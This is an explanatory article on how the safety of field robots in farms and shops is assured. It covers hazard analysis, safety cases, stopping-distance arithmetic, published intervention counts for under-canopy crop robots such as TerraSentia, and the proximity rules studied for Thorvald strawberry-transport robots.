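# Safety and Assurance of Field Robots in Agriculture and Retail

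## Where field robots work and what it means to assure one

A field robot is a mobile robot that works outside the fenced or controlled cell of a factory. Some field robots drive between crop rows or pull implements across open land; others scan supermarket shelves, wash floors or talk to customers. Engineers call these settings unstructured because the layout, surfaces, light and people in them change in ways that no designer can list in advance. Assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a robot is acceptably safe in its intended operating conditions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report of a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, includes testing, certification and compliance with standards among assurance activities. A robot may be safe before anyone can show that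 it is, but regulators and buyers can judge its safety only from the available evidence.

### Robots in use and robots on trial

Farm robots are most common in barns. EU CAP Network's *Current implementation of AI robotics in agriculture and forestry* (2025), the record of a European seminar, describes automated milking and feeding as widespread. A milking robot mostly stays put while the cow walks to it, so its makers don't have to solve the problem of driving among people. Arable farms are adopting robots more slowly. They use drones, driverless tractors and ground robots for weeding, fertilising and seeding, but the price and the difficulty of fitting new machines into existing systems deter buyers. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* summarises an industry study in which hybrid tractors are expected to come first. A person drives these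 to the field and then switches them to autonomous work.

The robots that fruit and vegetable growers adopt tend to carry things. FreshPlaza's *Produce robotics adoption focuses on workflow efficiency* lists autonomous carts in berry fields and harvest-assist platforms, which reduce walking and lifting for workers who still do the picking. Robotic weeding is more advanced than robotic picking. TechTarget's *AI and robotics yield bumper crops down on the farm* describes a 20-foot-wide laser weeder, but a tractor tows it, so the aiming is automated but not the driving.

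Some greenhouses use robots to pick strawberries and tomatoes, because growers there can arrange the plants and light to suit the machine. Outdoor picking robots are mostly still on trial. *Automated Harvesting* (2026), from Western Growers, an association of American produce growers, reports summer demonstrations in broccoli, romaine lettuce and celery. The association estimates that 2 to 3% of non-harvest work is automated. Non-harvest work takes a third of all farm worker hours and the fresh harvest takes the rest, where the association sees very limited progress. Very roughly, then, machines do 1% of the labour. Global Times' *As winter farming gets underway, robots take on tasks* describes a fruit-picking robot for hill orchards in China that needs about ten seconds per fruit and has reached demonstration use in Wuhan.

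Shops mostly have robots that clean, inform or inspect. *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern*, a release from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reports sales of more than 25,000 professional cleaning robots in 2024, chiefly floor cleaners for places such as airports, supermarkets and shopping centres. Sales of hospitality robots, which include machines that guide visitors and promote goods in stores, came to more than 42,000, and sales of farm robots, including milking machines, to almost 19,500. Supermarkets also use robots that photograph shelves to find gaps. Humanoids are at a much earlier stage. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, but most of their uses are narrow and many need a remote human operator.

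### Working without a fence

A conventional factory robot is safe largely because a fence keeps people away from it and opening the gate cuts the power, so the robot does not need to distinguish people from objects. Driverless carts in warehouses operate without a fence but still rely on a flat floor, a reliable map and trained staff. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes an attempt to apply that approach in an orchard. The researchers reviewed the standards for industrial carts, concluded that existing safety systems could not handle the variability of an orchard, and instead used ISO 13849-1, a general standard for machine safety.

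Outdoors, wet ground lengthens a robot's braking distance, and between April and July plants grow enough to hide a kneeling picker. Dust and low sun spoil camera images, and fog or rain can scatter the beam of a lidar, the laser scanner that many robots use to measure distance. Shops have level floors and steady light, but they also have glass doors, which a lidar beam may pass through, and displays that staff move overnight. The end of an aisle hides people much as foliage does, and those people, who may include small children, have had no training.

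Children are found on farms too, because many farms are also homes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 29 deaths in agriculture, forestry and fishing in the year to March 2026. Seven of those killed were members of the public, including three children. Moving or overturning vehicles killed eight people.

### What conventional machinery already does

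The other 22 were workers, out of 126 killed in all British industries that year, by HSE's provisional count. The sector has about 1% of the workforce, according to HSE's *Agriculture, forestry and fishing statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025), but had 17% of the deaths. Its rate was 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers, against 0.37 across all industries. Numbers this small vary from year to year, but HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) shows a similar pattern over five years, with a death rate 21 times the average. Moving vehicles striking people caused 23% of the sector's worker deaths in that period. FarmingUK's *Agriculture records Britain's highest estimated workplace injury rate* (2026) gives the newest official estimate for non-fatal injuries, 3,300 injured per 100,000 workers against 1,870 for all industries. RFD-TV's *Falls and Tractor Rollovers Continue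 Driving Farm Injuries and Deaths* repeats a public health agency's figure that tractors were involved in nearly 40% of farm deaths in the United States.

Shops are already much less dangerous than farms. The group of industries that includes retail has about half the average rate of fatal injury, so a shop robot has little existing danger to remove and could easily add to it.

On farms, the balance is harder to guess. A driverless tractor cannot crush its driver when it rolls over, but it also lacks a driver who might have noticed a child standing behind a wheel. Injury statistics for ordinary machinery cannot show which effect is larger, and it would take a very long time for a clean record for robots to show it. A rate of 8.09 deaths per 100,000 workers a year is about one death every 12,400 worker-years. If 500 robots each replaced one worker and were exactly as dangerous as the sector's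 average, we would expect a death about every 25 years. Developers therefore have to argue for safety in advance, using other evidence.

### A robot, a row and a picker

A hypothetical 300-kilogram robot drives between rows of raspberries at one metre per second, a slow walking pace. As it turns at the end of a row, a picker steps out from behind the canes.

The hazard, or possible source of harm, is a moving machine that has not detected a person. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Being pinned under 300 kilograms is severe at any speed, so most of the argument will be about probability, which depends on how often pickers step out and how often the robot fails to stop. The operating domain is the stated conditions in which the robot is supposed to work: these rows, in daylight, on firm ground, at no more than one metre per second, with trained adults about. During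 a school visit, the same robot is outside its domain because children are present.

Stopping for the picker is a safety function, meaning that its failure would raise the risk. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing safely. If a camera cable shakes loose, for example, the robot should halt. A working camera that fails to detect a person crouching among leaves is a separate problem, because nothing has broken.

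A robot makes a protective stop when it halts automatically because it has detected a person, an obstacle or a fault. Halting for a wet leaf, for example, is a false stop. If someone then has to walk over and restart the robot, the restart counts as an intervention. That person is often the supervisor, who watches one or more robots, on site or remotely, and can stop them.

Slow speed helps less than one might think. Let the robot take half a second to detect the picker and begin braking, and let it then lose one metre per second of speed every second. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the distance it travels is

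vt + v²/2a = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 metre.

The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop and travels one metre in that time. A picker who keeps walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.25 metres, so the robot has to detect the picker from 3.25 metres away. If the canes hide the picker until the two are two metres apart, the robot cannot stop in time, however good its camera is. At half its speed, the robot travels 0.375 metres while stopping and the picker covers 1.5 metres, for a total of 1.875 metres. The robot can then stop in time, with about 12 centimetres to spare.

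### The order of the work

Assurance usually begins with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways someone could get hurt. In one common method, failure mode and effects analysis, analysts ask how each part and step of a system could fail and what would follow. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) discusses an earlier analysis of this kind for a robot that treats strawberries with ultraviolet light. In that analysis, the riskiest case was the robot changing rows without having detected a person approaching from the side.

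The next step is to reduce the risk. By convention, the team first changes the design, such as by halving the speed at row ends, then relies on detection, and lastly on warnings and training. The team then writes testable safety requirements: the robot shall drive no faster than half a metre per second within three metres of a row end, and it shall begin braking within half a second when a standing or crouching person comes into view.

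Verification checks that the robot meets those requirements. Engineers run simulations, deliberately unplug cables, and drive the robot at dummies on a test track. Validation in the field checks whether the requirements were the right ones. During a week with real pickers, the team might see them duck under the wires halfway down the row, where the robot is still at full speed and no requirement covers them. The team would then return to the hazard analysis. Monitoring in use continues after the sale, with logs of stops, near misses and interventions, because the canes grow, the crew changes and the maker updates the software.

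### The safety case

A safety case brings all this together. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its usual sense: an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated place. The University of York team first issued SACE in 2022 and revised its verification stage in July 2026.

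The top-level claim in a SACE safety argument is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Two claims support it, that the robot is safe inside its operating domain and that it remains safe when it ends up outside. A robot may leave its domain because fog comes down or because it rolls through a gap in a hedge. Its developers have to show that it can recognise that it has left, and that it then does whatever carries the least risk. Stopping is the obvious choice in a crop row but a poor one on a farm track that lorries use.

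For the conditions the robot is designed to work in, the developers need a list of hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, a state of the surroundings and a decision by the robot. For example, the robot is turning at the end of a row, a picker is behind the canes, and the robot continues at full speed. The developers then need a safe operating concept, which is SACE's term for the rules and limits under which the robot avoids harm in those scenarios. They break each rule down into requirements on sensors, software and brakes, and each requirement needs evidence such as a test result. They must also look for dangers that their design introduces, such as a stop that locks the wheels and might tip the robot over on a slope.

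Much of SACE concerns confidence in the lists. If the domain model contains "doors" but does not mention glass, the analysis will miss the doors that lidar cannot detect. If it contains "people" without separating children from adults, the analysis may miss children. But too much detail makes the number of combinations unmanageable. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario for an open, complex place. Some scenarios inside the domain will go unnoticed, and there will be no protection against them. The aim is to keep their number small through outside review, simulation and comparison with field data.

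SACE has limits that matter on a farm. It covers only work before deployment, so monitoring in use needs a separate scheme, and it does not cover several robots working together. It also assumes an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe". Agreeing on that definition is arguably the hardest part, and Hawkins and colleagues note that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from an equivalent non-autonomous one.

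### Missed people and needless stops

A detector usually produces a score for how much a patch of image or a cluster of laser points resembles a person, and the robot stops when the score passes a threshold. For a given detector, lowering the threshold makes the robot miss fewer pickers but stop more often for leaves. Developers cannot eliminate both errors by adjusting the threshold.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off between false stops and missed people. The raspberry robot makes one stop-or-go decision a second, or 36,000 in a ten-hour day. If one decision in 10,000 is a false alarm, it makes between three and four false stops a day. It also encounters 20 people a day and misses 1% of them, or one person every five days. The owner is tired of walking out to restart it, so the maker raises the threshold for stopping. False stops fall to about one every three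 days, but misses rise to 5%, or about one person a day. Most of those people will step aside, but the design was not supposed to depend on that.

False stops are a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Each one may bring a person up to the machine, and a crew that has repeatedly restarted it for nothing will probably check less carefully the next time. Adding a second type of sensor helps, but there is still a trade-off between missed people and false stops. A robot that stops when either sensor reports a person will miss fewer people but stop more often for nothing, and requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect. Driving more slowly involves less of a trade-off, because the robot can take several readings before it has to decide whether to stop.

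Published methods test far more for missed obstacles than for false stops. *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025) compares a Japanese and a French set of tests. The Japanese testers place obstacles in front of and behind a tractor, which must warn and stop without touching them. Both countries use a standard obstacle that represents a seated person. The French tests add a heated child dummy, standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows, and a chamber that produces fog and rain. Before the fog and rain tests, the testers do a blank run with no obstacle, which would reveal a robot that mistakes fog for a person. Of all the tests described, this one bears most directly on false stops. But the robot stands still in the chamber, and the run is a poor substitute for a test among leaves moving in the wind.

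### Demonstrations and daily work

A demonstration has the same weakness to a greater degree. The maker picks the field, the hour and the weather, and sends its own engineers, who know which corner gives the robot trouble. The onlookers know a robot is coming. An engineer with a remote control may be doing part of the work, as often happens with humanoids. None of this is dishonest, and a demonstration proves that the robot can do the task at least once. But it gives very little idea of how often the robot will fail in ordinary use, with a seasonal crew and a dirty lens.

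A short demonstration gives limited evidence of safety, even if the robot makes no mistakes. A robot that misses one person in ten would still stop correctly 30 times out of 30 about 4% of the time, so a perfect result in 30 trials only just rules out a miss rate of 10%. To rule out a miss rate of one in 1,000 with similar confidence, the robot would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and those encounters would have to resemble daily work, including pickers who are crouching.

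At a workshop reported by Abeywickrama and colleagues, the regulators and assurance bodies wanted both simulation and physical tests, with trials in controlled places before wider deployment. They also wanted evidence of maintenance, recovery from malfunctions and reliability in harsh environments. A developer can collect most of this evidence only by leaving the robot at work for months and recording every time someone has to rescue it.

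## Crop-monitoring robots that drive under the leaves

Researchers have published counts of such rescues for several years for one kind of farm robot, TerraSentia. This small four-wheeled machine drives between rows of maize or soybean, underneath the leaves, and measures the plants. EarthSense, a company that grew out of the University of Illinois, makes it. *Robot*, a product page from TERRA-MEPP, the university project behind the machine, lists it as 20 by 13 by 13 inches, under 30 pounds (13.6 kilograms) and able to work for eight hours. EarthSense has over 100 of the robots, according to the University of Illinois.

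The main customers are plant breeders and crop scientists, who have to measure many varieties grown in small plots. Measuring by hand with a pole and calipers is slow, and a drone mostly photographs the tops of the plants. TerraSentia records video and lidar data from inside the crop, and EarthSense's software turns them into measurements of plant height, ear height (how far up the stalk the cob sits), stem diameter and leaf area index (the area of leaf above each unit of ground). *Breaking the field phenotyping bottleneck in maize with autonomous robots* (DeBruin, Aref and colleagues, 2025) describes field teams using several of the robots on nearly 200,000 plots in 142 fields in the United States and Canada over five years. This is well past the demonstration stage, but the robots had field teams with them, so it isn't evidence that they can work unattended.

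### Why satellite positioning fails

Many tractors steer by RTK, a form of satellite positioning that uses corrections from a fixed receiver to be accurate to within a few centimetres. RTK works less well under a canopy. *Under canopy navigation for an agricultural rover based on image* explains that leaves and stems weaken the signal and cause multipath errors, in which a signal bounces off something on its way to the receiver and makes the satellite seem further away than it is.

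The robot has very little room for such errors. Maize rows are about 75 centimetres apart and TerraSentia is 33 centimetres wide, which leaves 21 centimetres on each side if it is centred, and less given the thickness of the stalks. A row may be 400 metres long.

Lidar works without satellites, but it measures only where things are, so a hanging leaf that the robot could push aside looks much like a stalk that it can't. Early in the season, the plants are shorter than the robot and the horizontal beam passes over them.

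### From a camera image to the wheels

*Learned Visual Navigation for Under-Canopy Agricultural Robots* (Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues, 2021) describes CropFollow, which steers the TerraSentia robot with one forward-facing camera. The camera cost $30, compared with $1,500 for the lidar.

Each image goes to two neural networks. One estimates the robot's heading, the angle between the way it is pointing and the rows. The other estimates its placement, the distance to the left row as a fraction of the gap between the rows. If the rows are 75 centimetres apart and the networks output a heading of 4 degrees to the left and a placement of 0.4, the robot is 30 centimetres from the left row, 7.5 centimetres left of centre, and drifting further left.

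A filter then combines these estimates with wheel speed and the turning rate from a motion sensor. If a leaf briefly covers the lens and the networks give wrong estimates, the filter still gives some weight to the position predicted from the robot's recent motion. A controller uses the filtered position to plan a path back to the centre line within the robot's turning limits. The robot carries out only the first step of that path before the controller plans again from a newer estimate.

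To train the networks, the team needed images with known headings and placements. People are bad at judging these from a photograph, so the labellers drew lines along the crop rows and the horizon, and the team calculated the angles from those lines. On images kept out of training, the average error was about 2 degrees in heading and about 3 centimetres in placement, or 4% of the row gap. About one heading estimate in twenty was off by more than 4.7 degrees, and about one placement estimate in twenty was off by more than 7.5 centimetres.

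### Counting rescues

Sivakumar, Modi and colleagues tested CropFollow against an existing lidar system in 15 experiments across different growth stages, days and weather. The two systems drove the same routes one after the other, in random order. The researchers counted an intervention when the robot crashed into the stalks and a person had to step in.

CropFollow needed 10 interventions in 4,846 metres, or one every 485 metres. The lidar system needed 13 in 3,726 metres, or one every 286 metres. These averages come from different sets of routes, because the lidar system couldn't run on the early-season ones. On the late-season routes that both drove, CropFollow needed 7 interventions, or one every 532 metres.

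The paper reports the gap as statistically significant, but the totals for these two versions are weak evidence by themselves. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 13 would still occur about a quarter of the time. The versions without a motion sensor differ much more clearly, with 8 interventions against 72. Ten events are also too few to estimate an average precisely. If crashes happen at random, CropFollow's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 metres to a kilometre.

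Most of CropFollow's crashes happened at large gaps in the rows, which its training images did not include. The lidar system's designers had made it robust to gaps, but even a few leaves in front of the sensor could disrupt it. In a deliberately hard field with a sharp curve, gaps and weeds, CropFollow needed 3 interventions in 600 metres.

CropFollow also gave no measure of confidence, so the controller could not discount a bad estimate from a blocked camera. The network in its successor, CropFollow++, marks three points in the image: the vanishing point where the two rows seem to meet, and the points where the left and right rows cross the bottom edge. The system then uses geometry to calculate the heading and placement for the controller. *CA-Cut* (2025), a paper on training such networks, explains that the more usual approach, classifying every pixel by colour, often fails in the clutter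 under a canopy. A person can also see whether the three points are in the right place, which helps explain why a robot crashed.

Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating CropFollow++*, compared CropFollow++ with CropFollow over about 1.9 kilometres each, in late-season fields where leaves often blocked the camera. CropFollow++ had 13 collisions, or one every 146 metres, while CropFollow had 33, or one every 58 metres. CropFollow had travelled 485 metres per intervention in the 2021 tests, so the harder fields cut its figure by a factor of eight. The team also ran CropFollow++ for 25 kilometres on robots that plant cover crops between the rows.

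### Where performance stands in 2026

*LeCropFollow* (Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, gives much lower figures. Three systems each drove a TerraSentia along a 74.6-metre row of flowering maize 12 times. CropFollow++ averaged 5.3 collisions per run, a lidar system called CROW 6.5, and the team's own system, LeCropFollow, 5.1. After each collision, someone put the robot back in the middle of the row. On average, the systems collided once every 11 to 15 metres. None completed the row without a collision, and the longest distance without one was 38.9 metres.

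CropFollow++ went from 146 metres per collision to 14, even though Tommaselli and colleagues used its published network and tuned its controller for the field. They attribute the drop to uneven ground and dense leaves, and say earlier tests were generally in flatter, more uniform fields. Two of them had also worked on CropFollow++, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. For assurance, this drop matters more than the ranking of the three systems, because a buyer who relied on the 2024 figure would have expected the robot to travel about ten times as far between collisions as it did in this field.

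LeCropFollow's advantage over CropFollow++ is in gaps, where plants are missing from the row. The network in CropFollow++ produces a heatmap for each of its three points, showing how likely the point is to be at each place in the image. CropFollow++ uses only the heatmap's peak. In a gap, the heatmap is spread widely, and its peak is a precise but nearly meaningless position. LeCropFollow passes the whole heatmap to a planner, which predicts the outcome of many possible steering sequences and picks a good one. The planner learned by trial and error in a simulation with coloured cylinders for plants. *End-to-End Crop Row Navigation via LiDAR-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper that *LeCropFollow* cites, also used trial-and-error learning, but without a planner.

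LeCropFollow got through a gap that was 8.7 metres long on one side in 14 of 15 runs, CROW in 8 and CropFollow++ in 1. Many of LeCropFollow's remaining crashes came from bumps, fallen stalks and wheels that didn't follow the steering command, and better image processing won't fix most of those.

Changes in the crop's appearance also cause errors, which the robot may be able to correct in the field. In *AdaCropFollow*, Sivakumar, Magistri and colleagues trained CropFollow++ only on young maize and then tested it on images from three late-season settings. Its average placement error was 18 to 26% of the row gap, or 13 to 20 centimetres, which would use up most of the robot's clearance. Their method keeps the predictions that fit the known row spacing and camera height, corrects them to match that geometry, and retrains part of the network on them. With 1,000 unlabelled images, which take less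 than a minute of driving to collect, the error fell to between 4 and 6 centimetres. Retraining took about five minutes on a computer small enough for a robot to carry. These errors were measured on recorded images, and nobody has yet shown how many collisions the method would prevent. The method also needs a few good predictions to start from, which the old network may not supply if the field looks too different from its training images.

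*Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing* (2026), a field study of a robot with both legs and wheels, identifies the same gap in two earlier vineyard studies, which focused on how accurately their robots drove and paid less attention to how the robots failed in bad seasonal conditions.

### Predicting a crash before it happens

A robot could stop before a crash if its software predicted one. Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues trained a network called PAAD on TerraSentia data to make such predictions (*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, 2022). PAAD's warnings are learned estimates, whereas some other farm robots run checks against formal safety rules while driving.

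PAAD takes the camera image, 1,081 lidar distances and the path the controller plans to follow for roughly the next 1.8 metres, drawn as a line on a blank image. It outputs ten probabilities of failure, one for each step along that path. Three rival networks received the planned steering commands instead of a drawn path. Those commands are noisy because the wheels slip, and in one comparison the networks' predictions stayed the same whatever the robot was about to do. PAAD also learns how much weight to give each sensor, so the lidar can count for more when a leaf covers the camera.

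The training data took almost no extra work to produce. Whenever the robot failed during ordinary test drives, a person switched off the autonomy and moved it back to the centre of the row, and Ji and colleagues used the log of that takeover to label the moment as a failure. The data covered 4.1 kilometres of maize in autumn 2020. They trained PAAD on five days of driving, with 29,292 data points, of which 2,258 led to a failure, and tested it on two other days.

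PAAD's F1-score on those two days was 0.645, compared with 0.575 for the best competing method. The F1-score combines precision, the share of warnings that are right, with recall, the share of failures caught. A perfect detector scores 1. If PAAD's precision and recall were equal, about a third of its warnings would be wrong and it would miss about a third of the failures.

That score treats every data point separately. Ji and colleagues also replayed recordings of another 1.3 kilometres, in which people had intervened 11 times. They raised an alarm only when a weighted average of the ten probabilities exceeded one half three times in a row. PAAD caught 10 of the 11 failures and gave 9 false alarms, 8 of them in the 550 densely weedy metres. One competing method caught all 11 failures but gave more than 60 false alarms.

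Averaging along the path shortens the warning time, because the alarm goes off only when failure looks likely along roughly half of the path. A crash predicted only at the far end won't trigger it. The alarm therefore comes less than a metre ahead, or a little over a second at the test speed of 0.6 metres per second, which is enough time for a robot this small to stop.

Ji and colleagues intend a warning to stop the robot so that it can try a recovery manoeuvre, such as backing up, and then carry on. Their test used recordings, so no robot actually stopped or recovered. If every alarm had stopped the robot until a person arrived, the supervisor would have made 20 trips over those 1.3 kilometres (10 for correct warnings, 9 for false ones and 1 for the missed crash) instead of the original 11. There would have been less crop damage, but the system saves labour only if the robot can recover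 by itself after most warnings. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms are unavoidable when leaves block both sensors at once. A follow-up, *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (2023), concentrates on blocked sensors.

### Ten hectares and one supervisor

Ten hectares (100,000 square metres) planted in rows 0.75 metres apart has about 133 kilometres of lanes. At 0.9 metres per second, the target speed in the 2026 tests, one robot would need 41 hours to drive them all, or about five working days at TerraSentia's stated eight hours each. The table applies the published figures to that distance and leaves out the turns at the row ends.

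| Test | Metres per intervention | Interventions in ten hectares | Driving time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropFollow, 2021 | 485 | 275 | 9 minutes |
| Lidar system, 2021, late season | 286 | 465 | 5 minutes |
| CropFollow++, 2024, late season | 146 | 910 | 2.7 minutes |
| CropFollow, 2024, late season | 58 | 2,300 | 1 minute |
| LeCropFollow, 2026, flowering | 15 | 9,100 | 16 seconds |

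Suppose a rescue takes five minutes, mostly spent pushing through maize to reach a robot that may be 200 metres down a row. At the 2021 figure, each robot drives for nine minutes and then needs a five-minute rescue, which makes a 14-minute cycle. One supervisor can do 14 / 5 = 2.8 rescues in that time, so two robots would keep the supervisor busy for most of the day and three would be too many. At the CropFollow++ figure, the limit is one and a half robots. At the LeCropFollow figure, a single robot would need rescuing so often that the supervisor might as well walk behind it.

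For one person to look after ten robots, each robot would have to drive for 45 minutes, or about 2.4 kilometres, between rescues. That is five times the 2021 figure, and it assumes that no two robots need rescuing at the same time. Real failures bunch together, so the robots would have to drive even longer between rescues.

These numbers are less discouraging for breeders than for farmers. A breeder's plots may cover much less than ten hectares, and the alternative to a robot is a crew with measuring poles. A robot that measures the plants on both sides can also skip every second lane, which halves the count. A weeding robot has to drive every lane several times a season, and the farmer's alternative is a tractor.

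### What the measure leaves out

Metres per intervention measures reliability. It is easy to understand, and hard to fake if the testers publish the route. A buyer can also use it to roughly estimate how much labour the robot will need. But it varies greatly with the field, as the table shows, and a crash that flattens a plant counts the same as one that breaks the robot.

It also contains almost no information about harm to people, because the tests counted collisions with maize. A robot that cannot detect people could get a perfect score in an empty field, and adding a good person detector would probably worsen its score, because some false stops would need a restart. CropFollow's networks estimate a heading and a placement, and neither output can represent a person crouching in the row. LeCropFollow's planner cannot command a stop, since its slowest permitted speed is 0.1 metres per second.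 Any protective stop would have to come from another part of the robot.

The supervisor isn't much of a safeguard either. In July the maize is taller than a person, so the supervisor can't see most of the robots, and is often deep in a row recovering one.

### Light and slow

The safety argument therefore depends mostly on the robot's mass and speed. At one metre per second, a 13.6-kilogram robot has 6.8 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 70 centimetres. The 300-kilogram raspberry robot described earlier has 150 joules at the same speed and can pin a person against a post. An adult can push TerraSentia away or pick it up. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at the same rate as the raspberry robot, it stops within a metre.

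This argument does not apply to every scouting robot. Grainswest's *Tech 2026* (2026) describes TerraScout, a robot that drives over the field at 19 to 24 kilometres per hour, photographing a strip 18 metres wide. At its top speed, each kilogram of the robot has 44 times as much kinetic energy as at one metre per second, and with the same reaction time and braking it would need about 26 metres to stop. It therefore has to detect people from far away, whereas a TerraSentia that failed to detect someone would probably only bruise their shin.

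Low mass and speed reduce the severity of any contact, so the developers can tolerate a much higher probability of it. This evidence is unusually reliable because checking it takes little more than a kitchen scale and a stopwatch, and it doesn't depend on the season or on how a neural network performs in a new field. The speed limit itself still has to work, however. California's proposal to exempt small, slow machines from its operator rule fits the same reasoning.

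Some hazards remain. People could easily trip over a 33-centimetre-high robot among leaves, its wheels could catch fingers, and a small child's face is at about the robot's height when the child sits in the row. These hazards are unlikely to kill anyone, but a developer would still have to list and address them, perhaps with wheel guards, a flag on a pole and a rule against running the robot when children are nearby.

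The argument also applies to this particular machine, not to every robot that runs its software. CropFollow++ has already steered robots that plant cover crops, and weeding is an obvious next job. A robot that carries seed or blades is heavier, sharper or both, so its developers would have to show that it can detect people, an ability that none of these row-following tests measured.

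## Strawberry robots working among pickers

A robot that collects fruit from strawberry pickers has to detect people all day because it repeatedly drives up to them. The University of Lincoln and Saga Robotics, which makes the Thorvald farm robot, studied how robots can do this safely in the MeSAPro project, dated by the university to 2020–2022. It was part of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a partnership between the University of York and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. According to the University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)*, the team set out to define safety requirements for the robot's software and find ways to catch unsafe behaviour. It also planned to formally verify parts of the software, which means checking a mathematical model of them instead of relying on trial runs.

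### Thorvald and its jobs

The Norwegian University of Life Sciences developed the first Thorvald in 2014, according to Roythornes, a British law firm, and Saga Robotics has since developed several versions. MeSAPro used Thorvald II, a modular machine that its owners can rebuild for different jobs. All four wheels steer, so in open space it can drive sideways as well as forwards. British growers mostly raise strawberries on tables inside polytunnels, long tunnels of plastic sheeting. Thorvald can drive between two rows of tables or straddle a single row.

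Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, describe four jobs for the robot, of which carrying trays involves people the most. A picker fills a tray and calls the robot, which brings an empty one. The picker swaps the trays, and the robot drives to the end of the row and waits for the next call. Once it has a full load, it leaves the tunnel and takes the fruit along a footpath to a collection point.

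In the second job, a robot arm picks the fruit while Thorvald moves slowly along the row. Arms are still slower than experienced pickers, so people have to work in the same tunnels. The third job is scouting, in which the robot follows a fixed pattern and photographs the plants, for example to count fruit for a yield forecast. The fourth job is treating mildew with ultraviolet light.

Carrying trays looks like the easiest of these jobs to sell, since it leaves the difficult part, picking, to people. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board's *Grower Summary* (2021) put the saving in labour costs at 20% if robots did the transport, but noted that no such robots were commercially available yet.

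### Who meets the robot, and where

The MeSAPro team did a separate hazard analysis for each job. Guevara and colleagues later dropped scouting from their injury calculations because the other three jobs already include all of its hazards. They divided the remaining encounters between people and robots into planned ones, such as a picker loading a tray, and unplanned ones, such as a visitor walking over to look. The table gives the main encounters and the rule for each.

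| Encounter | What the robot is doing | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Picker in the same row | Collecting trays or picking | Stand still while the picker is within 1.2 metres |
| Picker in the next row | Collecting trays or picking | Carry on |
| Worker on a footpath | Taking trays to the collection point | Stand still while the worker is within 1.2 metres |
| Anyone near an ultraviolet treatment | Treating plants | Stop if the person is within 7 metres, even in another row |

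Most of the harm would come from collisions, typically because a failed component stops the robot from detecting someone nearby. Ultraviolet light can injure skin and eyes without contact, which is the reason for the 7-metre distance. People's own behaviour can also lead to harm, since a trained picker knows what the robot is about to do but a visitor may not know that it can move.

The footpath deserves more attention than its single row in the table, because the robot can move sideways on this wider path into someone standing beside it. Inside a tunnel, it can only go forwards or backwards.

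The resulting safety requirements include coloured beacons and speakers that signal to people what the robot is doing or about to do. They also include a human detection system built from sensors such as lidar, infrared cameras and cameras that measure both colour and depth. Combining sensors helps because each has limitations. A horizontal laser scan of a strawberry tunnel contains many table legs, which look much like a picker's legs. Colour images show the difference, except when foliage covers most of the picker.

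The robot has to track people between images as well as detect them in each one. Tracking means working out that the person in this image is the one from the last image, now half a metre closer. Without it, the robot cannot tell a picker who is walking towards it from one who is standing still.

### The 1.2-metre rule

The distances come from research on how people share space. Guevara and colleagues divide the area around each person into four zones: intimate (up to 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (beyond 3.6 metres). The robot may move only while it is in the social or public zone of the nearest person who counts as at risk.

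This gives the robot two options, moving or standing still. When somebody is within 1.2 metres, it is not allowed even to back away. That is sensible in a tunnel, where a second picker may be standing behind it, but it means that after loading a tray, the picker has to step back 1.2 metres before the robot can leave. If the picker carries on picking beside it, the robot has to wait.

A robot cannot necessarily stop within a distance that people find comfortable. The raspberry robot described earlier illustrates this, though Thorvald's brakes may be better or worse. The raspberry robot needs a metre to stop from one metre per second. If it starts braking when a stationary picker is 1.2 metres away, it stops 20 centimetres from them. If the picker is walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second, the two collide while the robot is still moving. To stop before touching that picker, the robot would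 have to be travelling at about 0.2 metres per second when it began to brake.

The robot has to slow down well before it comes within 1.2 metres of a picker. It could reasonably start slowing at 3.6 metres, the edge of the public zone, because the raspberry robot needed 3.25 metres to stop for a picker walking towards it. This only works if the picker isn't hidden from the robot at that distance.

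The exemption for the next row seems to be the most questionable part of the rule. Guevara and colleagues justify it on the grounds that the robot cannot move sideways between the tables. There is also a strong practical reason for it, because a robot that stopped for every picker on the far side of a table would hardly move during a harvest. But a picker can duck under a table to fetch something and enter the robot's row at very close range, and until that moment the rule allows the robot to ignore them.

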